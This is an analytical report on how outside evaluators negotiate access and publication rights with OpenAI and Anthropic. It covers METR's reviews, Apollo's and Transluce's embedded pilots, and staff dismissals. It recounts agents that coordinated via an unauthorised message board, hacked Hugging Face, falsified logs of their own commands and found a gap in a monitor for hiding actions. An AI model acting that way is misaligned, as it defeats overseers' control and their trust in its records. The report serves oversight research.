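OpenAI also says it tries to enable publication, and it named reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that had appeared after its review. These show that OpenAI approves some reports, but not whether it has refused others. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. This removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI can still veto publication.

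Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst harm a malicious user could do by retraining it. Outside assessors reviewed the method and recommended changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

### METR's reports on GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before it was published in August 2025, and METR disclosed this in a "note on independence". METR also included such a note in its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, explaining that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

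Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

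The checklist's missing details matter most because METR relied on the checklist. Test scores alone cannot show whether a developer has trained a model in a way that hides its abilities, so the evaluator has to ask the developer. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated, for example, that its training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR had not verified these statements and assumed they were true. One entry in the summary, on METR's assumptions about how fast models might improve, says only that OpenAI had shared confidential information. The removals from the GPT-5 report made its conclusions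 harder for anyone else to check, though Sato may well be right that they left those conclusions unchanged.

Neither report shows whether OpenAI would approve a report containing very bad news. METR had looked for two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and AI that can keep itself running without human help. Both times, it concluded that further development along the same lines was unlikely to produce either one soon.

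### Two reviews of one Anthropic report

Anthropic kept a veto over METR's review of its February 2026 Risk Report but let METR tell people that the review was under way. In the section METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research.

Under the terms in the appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic redacted nothing. It could also have vetoed the whole review, a power METR hopes to remove from future agreements. But METR could mention at any time that it was reviewing the report, so people would have known to ask why if no review had appeared. The ferry contract's ban on public statements prevents this.

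METR found faults in Anthropic's main evidence, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none of them believed it could. Five had initially given other answers, and Anthropic had gone back to them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

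METR also criticised the answer options. The lowest was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. Even 16 clear answers in that box could not have shown that the risk was very low.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer. Reviewing only the corrected report would conceal the error, but a review of the uncorrected report would soon criticise a sentence that no longer existed. METR (2026) therefore published both an original review and an updated one on 8 May, and recommended that people read the original.

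A comment period normally hides this kind of improvement. The sponsor sees a criticism in draft, fixes the fault and asks the analyst to delete the criticism, so nobody else learns what the analyst found. Because both reviews are available here, readers can see the error and credit Anthropic for agreeing to correct it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but considered the evidence in the company's report inadequate. It based its judgement of the risk largely on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research in the months since its release. Anthropic could have blocked METR's criticism and did not, although the favourable conclusion must have made it easier to accept.

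### A report on four companies

Later in May, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report itself, and none of the companies had a right to approve it. They "had no editorial control", METR said in posts collected on backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

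Each company could also withdraw for any reason, without the public knowing, until it had approved the first disclosure. If a fifth company had joined, read an alarming private report about itself and left, the public report would still have described four companies, and readers would have had no reason to suspect there had been a fifth. There is no evidence that this happened, but the terms would have concealed it.

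Companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that companies had removed interesting supporting details with no note in the text, and that its bar for objecting was fairly high.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for them to take part, since an unflattering conclusion about four competitors does less commercial damage than one about a single firm. But the report is little help to a customer who wants to know which company controls its agents best.

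METR judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make it hard to stop. Under the supplier terms, OpenAI could have prevented METR from publishing such an unflattering finding.

The new terms did not carry over to reports on single models. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve. METR had not needed OpenAI's approval to write about the company in the Frontier Risk Report about a month earlier. Some of the information in the two reports overlapped, because OpenAI had updated its answers to the Frontier Risk Report's questionnaire for the new evaluation.

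### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible, and then announced that METR would carry out a third-party assessment.

METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

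Two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on its models.

On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. These covered which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and why, and whether they had cooperated or hidden their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question because many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, though a "yes" would shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

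Under the agreement, the investigators also could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI chose the period covered, which ran from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the message board, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

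OpenAI planned one two-day visit, but the investigators made three, totaling six days on site, because their early drafts showed how much evidence was missing. Their main evidence was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Evidence | What happened to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | They submitted it on 1 August, warning that they could not draw confident conclusions, and revised it the next day after OpenAI's comments |
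| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them and question staff | They submitted it on 7 August, warning that most of the relevant activity was missing; OpenAI sent comments and redactions on 12 August |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | They submitted it on 19 August; OpenAI sent two more rounds of redactions and comments, the last on 24 August |

After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble. On the second visit, the investigators picked out 15 messages about the attack, searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators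 back to study a much fuller set.

That set changed the findings by showing that some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so a transcript could list a different command from the one that had run. The investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. Anyone publishing a report in early August would have missed this and relied on the transcripts with less caution.

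OpenAI deserves credit for supplying most of the missing evidence after confirming through its own check that what it had provided was incomplete. It could have let the report appear with a warning about missing data. But the investigators could only ask for data, not retrieve it themselves. If OpenAI had stopped after the second visit, they could have done little except describe what was missing.

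### Redactions and edits to the Hugging Face report

The investigators had a firm right to publish only the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Nearly everything they had learned was non-public, so OpenAI could in principle have cut the report to little more than a description of the terms.

OpenAI used the power much more narrowly. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model involved. A note in the public report marks where the training background was removed.

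The investigators state on the first page that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The statement is useful because they could have withheld or qualified it if OpenAI had insisted on deleting something important and refused to let them describe the gap. Readers must still trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

The statement on redactions also covers only missing information. OpenAI commented on the writing as well, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Many of these edits may have improved the report, which is more than 70 pages long and covers events that are hard to follow. But the statement would still be true if an author moved a damaging finding from page 3 to page 60. The investigators described their edits only in general terms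 so, unlike with METR's two reviews of Anthropic's report, readers cannot see what the company's comments changed.

In a footnote, the investigators also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future serious incidents had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. Their concern was partly for the public, which could lose more if such investigations ended than it would gain from one blunter report. But an investigator can make the same argument after every incident, and readers cannot tell how much it softened this report.

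The investigators could still give their own opinions elsewhere. That week one of them called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added a disclaimer that the post did not represent the views of the author's employer or fellow investigators.

OpenAI drew on the investigators' work to write its own account of the incident, which it published on the same day as their report. OpenAI had commented on several drafts of that report, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and the agreed scope did not include checking its claims.

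### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argued that no other industry would call this investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions and kept the power to redact. It could also decline to invite METR back or stop providing free computing, while taking credit for its openness. Some critics blamed only OpenAI and thought the investigators had done well under the circumstances. Another thought METR should have publicly withdrawn, arguing that the agents had begun to coordinate before the period METR was allowed to study.

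Critics also objected that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators had raised this problem themselves, reporting that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading and that they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. But many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators also could not question the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers had no access either.

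The investigators responded to the complaint about root causes by pointing out that these were outside the agreed scope, as they had stated in the report. They also wrote in the report that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and having staff answer questions during an unusually busy period. They considered the exercise a strong precedent for bringing in outsiders while a company is still investigating an incident.

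The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the investigation's limits, so calling it "independent" is generous. But the report was more than publicity for OpenAI. The investigators found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but very rarely held back, and they found no case of an agent trying to alert a human. OpenAI could have redacted these findings and didn't, which makes the answers to the seven questions more credible but is no evidence about the questions the investigators could not pursue.

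Whether the investigators should have withdrawn is harder to judge. OpenAI had already announced METR's involvement, so a public withdrawal would have embarrassed the company, and the investigators may have had more bargaining power than they used. But if they had threatened to leave and OpenAI had refused to widen the scope, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents did.

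## Agreements for evaluators working inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and report what they found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), which covered a dispute over access that broke out in December.

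Neither promise settled who would control the evidence. An evaluator may be free to write that a model deceives its users but not to publish the transcripts that would persuade a sceptic. In its September statement, OpenAI said that assessors should control their findings and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information, but it did not explain what happens when a finding contains such information. OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before any testing, so a developer could still limit the questions evaluators investigated.

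### The October negotiations

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

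Developers' fear that evaluators could leak secrets to competitors is reasonable, because a few small organisations evaluate several competing developers. CNBC (2026) reported that METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But a veto over publication does little to stop such leaks, since an evaluator who wanted to pass a secret to a competitor would not put it in a public report. Rules on devices and conflicts of interest address the danger more directly. A report can also reveal a secret by accident, but a right to redact is enough to prevent that.

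Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

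These replies do not refute much of the Reuters account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text, but a company without that right can still keep much of the control through a confidentiality term. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The definition of confidential information in OpenAI's own 2025 excerpts was broad enough to cover an evaluator's conclusions.

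Some evidence supports Anthropic's claim that it treated established evaluators differently. On 22 September METR published a summary of its unpaid evaluation of the model Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but that METR approved the final text. Anthropic may still have asked for more control over embedded work, in which METR would see far more of the company.

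Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October, one person told Reuters, and a later report described the company as more open in negotiations. Reuters did not publish its first account until the following week, so the publicity cannot have caused the change, although reporters' questions might have contributed. All the sources are anonymous, and outsiders would need the draft contracts to tell how much Anthropic changed its position in those three days.

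### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is creating three tiers of access, Reuters reported. Evaluators at the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. At the third, they also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

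METR is the only evaluator at the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how models are designed internally. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Anthropic's staff may discuss other subjects with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misbehaving models.

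Enforceable agreements bind the six evaluators and separate them from the rest of METR, including researchers on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets without restricting the report, but it also means that most METR staff cannot check their colleagues' evidence before the organisation endorses a finding.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. It says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing or of how it trains models. Training details are the harder case, because how a company trained a model may be the best explanation of why the model misbehaves.

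METR can also describe Anthropic's redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. It could write, for example, that Anthropic had removed the evidence for a conclusion about a safety monitor and that METR saw no good reason to remove it. Readers could not examine the evidence, but they would know that METR had seen it and objected to its removal. The October terms also remove the veto Anthropic held over METR's review of its February risk report.

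The biology nonprofit SecureBio is at the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Such a review could contain details that help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic could redact those details without having the power to block the whole review. Anthropic says it requires its approval for new evaluators' reports because the evaluators are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship with the company.

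SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval for its report. This can be useful, because new evaluators make mistakes and a developer is often the first to notice them. But Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. The report may decide whether SecureBio gets them, which gives it a reason to be gentle. The harm is limited because Anthropic has announced that the review is under way, so people would notice if the report never appeared.

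The first tier also falls short of Anthropic's own standard. According to Infobae, the company says outside evaluators of its most advanced models need expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions. An evaluator that needs approval to publish lacks that freedom. The tier makes more sense as a probation period than as a permanent arrangement, and Anthropic could show that it intends the tier to be temporary by setting a date for the veto to end.

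### Accenture's Faculty

Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, before METR. Faculty is to evaluate models, try to make them and their safeguards fail, and check whether they behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, it had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty's right to publish is therefore unclear.

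Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and justified this by the urgency of the task. CNBC reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money in the long term. Accenture has reason to keep Anthropic happy beyond the evaluation fee, because the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide noted that the evaluators' open letter of September argued against significant commercial ties of this kind. A large consultancy would normally fear losing one client less than a small nonprofit would, but Accenture could also lose sales to other customers if it fell out with Anthropic.

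### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had tried a form of embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October.

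A short summary was defensible because a detailed description of an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker or an agent exploit it. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The agreement also let OpenAI redact sensitive information but did not give the researchers the right to disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI had told Reuters earlier in October that evaluators could disclose major redactions, so its practice varied more than that statement suggested. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

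On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said they could publish their findings after it redacted confidential information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on conflicts of interest, "cool off periods" and "responsible disclosure periods". Responsible disclosure usually means waiting for a company to fix a fault before describing it in public, so evaluators with a right to publish under such a protocol may still have to wait.

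### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to about 500 working days, compared with a combined 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigators.

Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage this behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it while in use by OpenAI's own staff, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans one public report on the training claim and another on the other three. Each will include the questions Apollo could not answer.

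OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and data, results from reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for some responses over others), and intermediate versions of models for Apollo to query. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because they could be unfavourable.

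The same principle applies to finished reports. In a passage quoted by the blog thezvi, Apollo says OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The rule against removing unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce by itself. A damaging finding about training will nearly always contain something confidential, and OpenAI can cite that as its reason for removing the finding. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is more useful because it does not require anyone to prove a motive. If Apollo concluded that training had rewarded a model for hiding its errors, OpenAI could remove the records of those rewards, but Apollo could still publish the conclusion and tell readers that it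 rested on evidence they could not see. OpenAI could have blocked the whole report under its 2025 supplier terms.

Apollo faces stricter rules on speaking to staff. It may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported that Apollo must also send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI.

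Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal confirmation of the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

An attestation rule has a legitimate purpose. Employees can be wrong or know only some of the facts, and a company may fairly object if an evaluator presents a remark over lunch as an established fact. A formal statement is also more useful to readers than an anonymous one, because the company is answerable for it if it is false.

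Suppose an employee tells Apollo that an important monitor stopped working for a week in March. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for the failure in the monitor's records if it has access to those from March. If it doesn't have that access, Apollo can report the refusal. How much the report tells readers depends on how much detail Apollo is allowed to give. Readers would learn far more from "OpenAI declined to confirm whether a monitor had failed," which is a serious warning, than from "OpenAI declined one attestation," which means almost nothing.

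Apollo calls its freedom to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks earlier, had argued that outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The November agreement gives Apollo less access than it had asked for, letting it study only the parts of training that OpenAI has agreed to show.

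### Transluce, METR and Goodfire

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a shorter and narrower assignment. From early December, its staff have six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

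Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second category is much broader than Anthropic's predefined categories, since almost everything Transluce sees inside OpenAI will be non-public. Transluce can say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list its access requests and which ones OpenAI approved or declined.

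The agreement also bans Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will study at least one. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in a released model but missed it in an internal one, Transluce could publicly report only the success, though its general statement about restrictions might hint at a problem. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep an unannounced model secret, but an internal model can do harm before any customer uses it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

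Transluce will send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management. It can also take disagreements over access or redactions to the committee. The committee could act on a finding about an internal model even though the public would not learn of it.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run, METR can choose its own priorities and design its own tests. It can question intermediate versions of the model and read records from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. A separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring was still preliminary and had no agreed scope.

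METR's task at OpenAI is therefore deeper but narrower than at Anthropic, where it can publish on risks, incidents and company practices in general. It takes no payment for such work, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It can afford this because donors have committed about $71 million to it over six months, CNBC reported, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers will watch OpenAI's training runs, help to remove unwanted behaviour and work on making models behave as intended. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The work is closer to helping build safer models than to inspecting them. It may prevent more harm than a critical report would, but Goodfire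 will have less distance from the systems it is helping to repair.

Critics argued that the four agreements together fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, in a story republished by Boise State Public Radio, that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The blog thezvi pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each evaluator and, in many cases, approve the members of the evaluator's team.

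OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Approving staff can be a reasonable security check, and Transluce says OpenAI may screen the Transluce team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company that gives outsiders only a few selected systems and contacts has not given them the access an employee has.

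### The agreements compared

The table leaves out Faculty, whose publication terms were unsettled when Anthropic announced its role. A dash means the table gives no term, though the agreement may have one.

| Agreement | Company veto | Grounds for redaction | Right to describe redactions | Use of staff interviews | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Yes | Approval covers the whole report | — | — | — |
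| Anthropic and METR | No | Narrow categories defined in advance | Yes, including whether they were justified | Staff may talk as to a colleague, except on excluded subjects | METR takes no payment |
| OpenAI and Apollo | No | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on conclusions | Approved staff; needs attestation or independent proof to publish | Apollo's usual policy is to charge a market price |
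| OpenAI and Transluce | Only over results on internal models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affect conclusions | Selected researchers provide context | No payment; OpenAI covers computing |
| OpenAI and METR | No | Confidential information | — | — | METR takes no payment |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | No | Confidential information | — | — | — |

On paper, METR's agreement with Anthropic gives an evaluator the most freedom to publish. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most explicit about what happens when the company will not confirm something. A future agreement could combine the two, since a right to criticise redactions does not help with a fact the evaluator heard from an employee and cannot prove.

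### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

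All three had been closely involved with the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors bargain over small improvements to their access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

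Both explanations could be true, since an employee who gives an evaluator a confidential document is communicating with an evaluator and may also be breaking a rule. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what information the three employees had handled, whether they had permission to share it, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did something similar, none of which is public. The three employees' involvement in the investigation and the timing of the dismissals are grounds for suspicion but do not prove retaliation. OpenAI's statement identifies a category of misconduct but no particular act, so outsiders cannot check it.

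OpenAI has strong reason to enforce its rules on sensitive information, especially when many outsiders are about to enter the building. If it ignored a real breach because the recipient was a safety evaluator, its other confidentiality rules would have little force. It could reduce the damage that enforcement does to evaluation by telling staff exactly what they may share with evaluators, and by having someone outside the management chain review any dismissal that involves contact with them.

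The dismissals can affect what evaluators learn even if OpenAI had good cause. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. That is his account of private conversations, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. But employees may keep quiet about a problem if they think silence is safer, even when they aren't certain they would be punished for speaking.

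### Why evaluators need sources

Even an evaluator that is free to publish everything it knows is limited by what it can find out, and the companies have far more records than a small team can read in a few months. An employee can tell the team that a test never worked properly, or that a crucial discussion took place in a different department. Von Arx said such conversations "help you find your blind spots". Once the evaluator knows where to look, it may be able to prove the point from documents without quoting the employee.

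Apollo's terms make this harder because OpenAI chooses most of the people Apollo can speak to. OpenAI may choose them for their knowledge, but it is unlikely to include its most dissatisfied staff. Formal conversations are also recorded, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). An accurate record protects both sides if they later disagree about what someone said, but it may discourage employees from saying anything awkward.

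The attestation rule can expose a source too. If only three employees knew that the monitor had failed in March, OpenAI could infer from Apollo's request for confirmation that one of them had probably talked. Apollo could hide the request among several others, or search for documents first, but neither method is certain to work. A careful evaluator might decide not to ask, and readers of its report would then see no refused attestation from which to tell that something was missing.

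Private interviews would reduce the risk. METR proposed that developers allow them on 14 October, a day before Anthropic announced its tiers. Anthropic's rule that staff can treat METR's team like colleagues partly allows this, because an employee needs no special permission for an ordinary conversation. The rule will help only if staff believe the company will not later punish them for what they said.

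### Early reports and the dispute over Apollo's access

METR has published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report since Anthropic announced the new tiers, dated 20 October and 5 November. They are weak evidence about the third tier, because METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports under earlier agreements and the October review appeared only five days after the announcement. METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. A critical report on those incidents would be a better test of Anthropic's promise not to veto.

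OpenAI's arrangements led to a dispute with Apollo before producing a report. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks. According to Infobae, which relayed a TechCrunch report, Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

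Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Much of what the two sides said is compatible. OpenAI may have given Apollo extensive access to one very large run, while Apollo needs evidence from other models and other stages of development.

The difference matters because of the claims Apollo agreed to assess. One was that no model has tried to undermine its controls during internal use. A single attempt would disprove this, but finding none in one training run would do little to confirm it, because an attempt might have happened elsewhere. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

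Because Apollo had the right to discuss its conditions, readers at least learned early that its access was narrow. If the agreement had forbidden such statements, they might have learned this only from the final report, or not at all. Chen's reply suggests that using the right can still strain relations with the company, which will decide whether to grant Apollo's next request for access.

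## What may be withheld, and how disputes can be settled

The agreements that AI companies signed in the autumn of 2026 allow them to redact confidential information, but most leave room to argue about what is confidential. A company may ask an evaluator to remove a passage because it contains a secret, because it is wrong, because it is embarrassing, or for all three reasons. If removing a detail, waiting a few weeks or correcting a mistake would meet the company's concern, that concern does not justify blocking the conclusion.

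### Reasons for withholding

| Company's reason | Suitable remedy | Could it justify blocking a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Redaction | Rarely, because the evaluator can usually reword it |
| Personal data | Redaction | No |
| Legal privilege | Redaction of the legal advice | No, if other evidence supports the conclusion |
| Details that would help an attacker | Redaction, or delay until a repair | Sometimes, for a limited time |
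| Factual error | Correction | No, though the evaluator may decide to drop it |
| Fear that companies will stop inviting evaluators | Concessions before the work starts | No |

Trade secrets cause the hardest disputes. A person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Suppose a company's training rewards a model for finishing tasks quickly, and the model learns to skip safety checks. A rival might pay a lot for the exact reward formula, but would gain much less from reading that the training encouraged skipping checks. The evaluator can publish that finding without revealing the formula.

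The amount of material disclosed also matters. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on work by Apollo Research, note that training data of this kind is sensitive mainly in bulk. A few examples could persuade a sceptical reader without giving a competitor much to copy. Occasionally the existence of a technique is itself secret. Even then, an evaluator could write that a training method it cannot describe made the model more deceptive.

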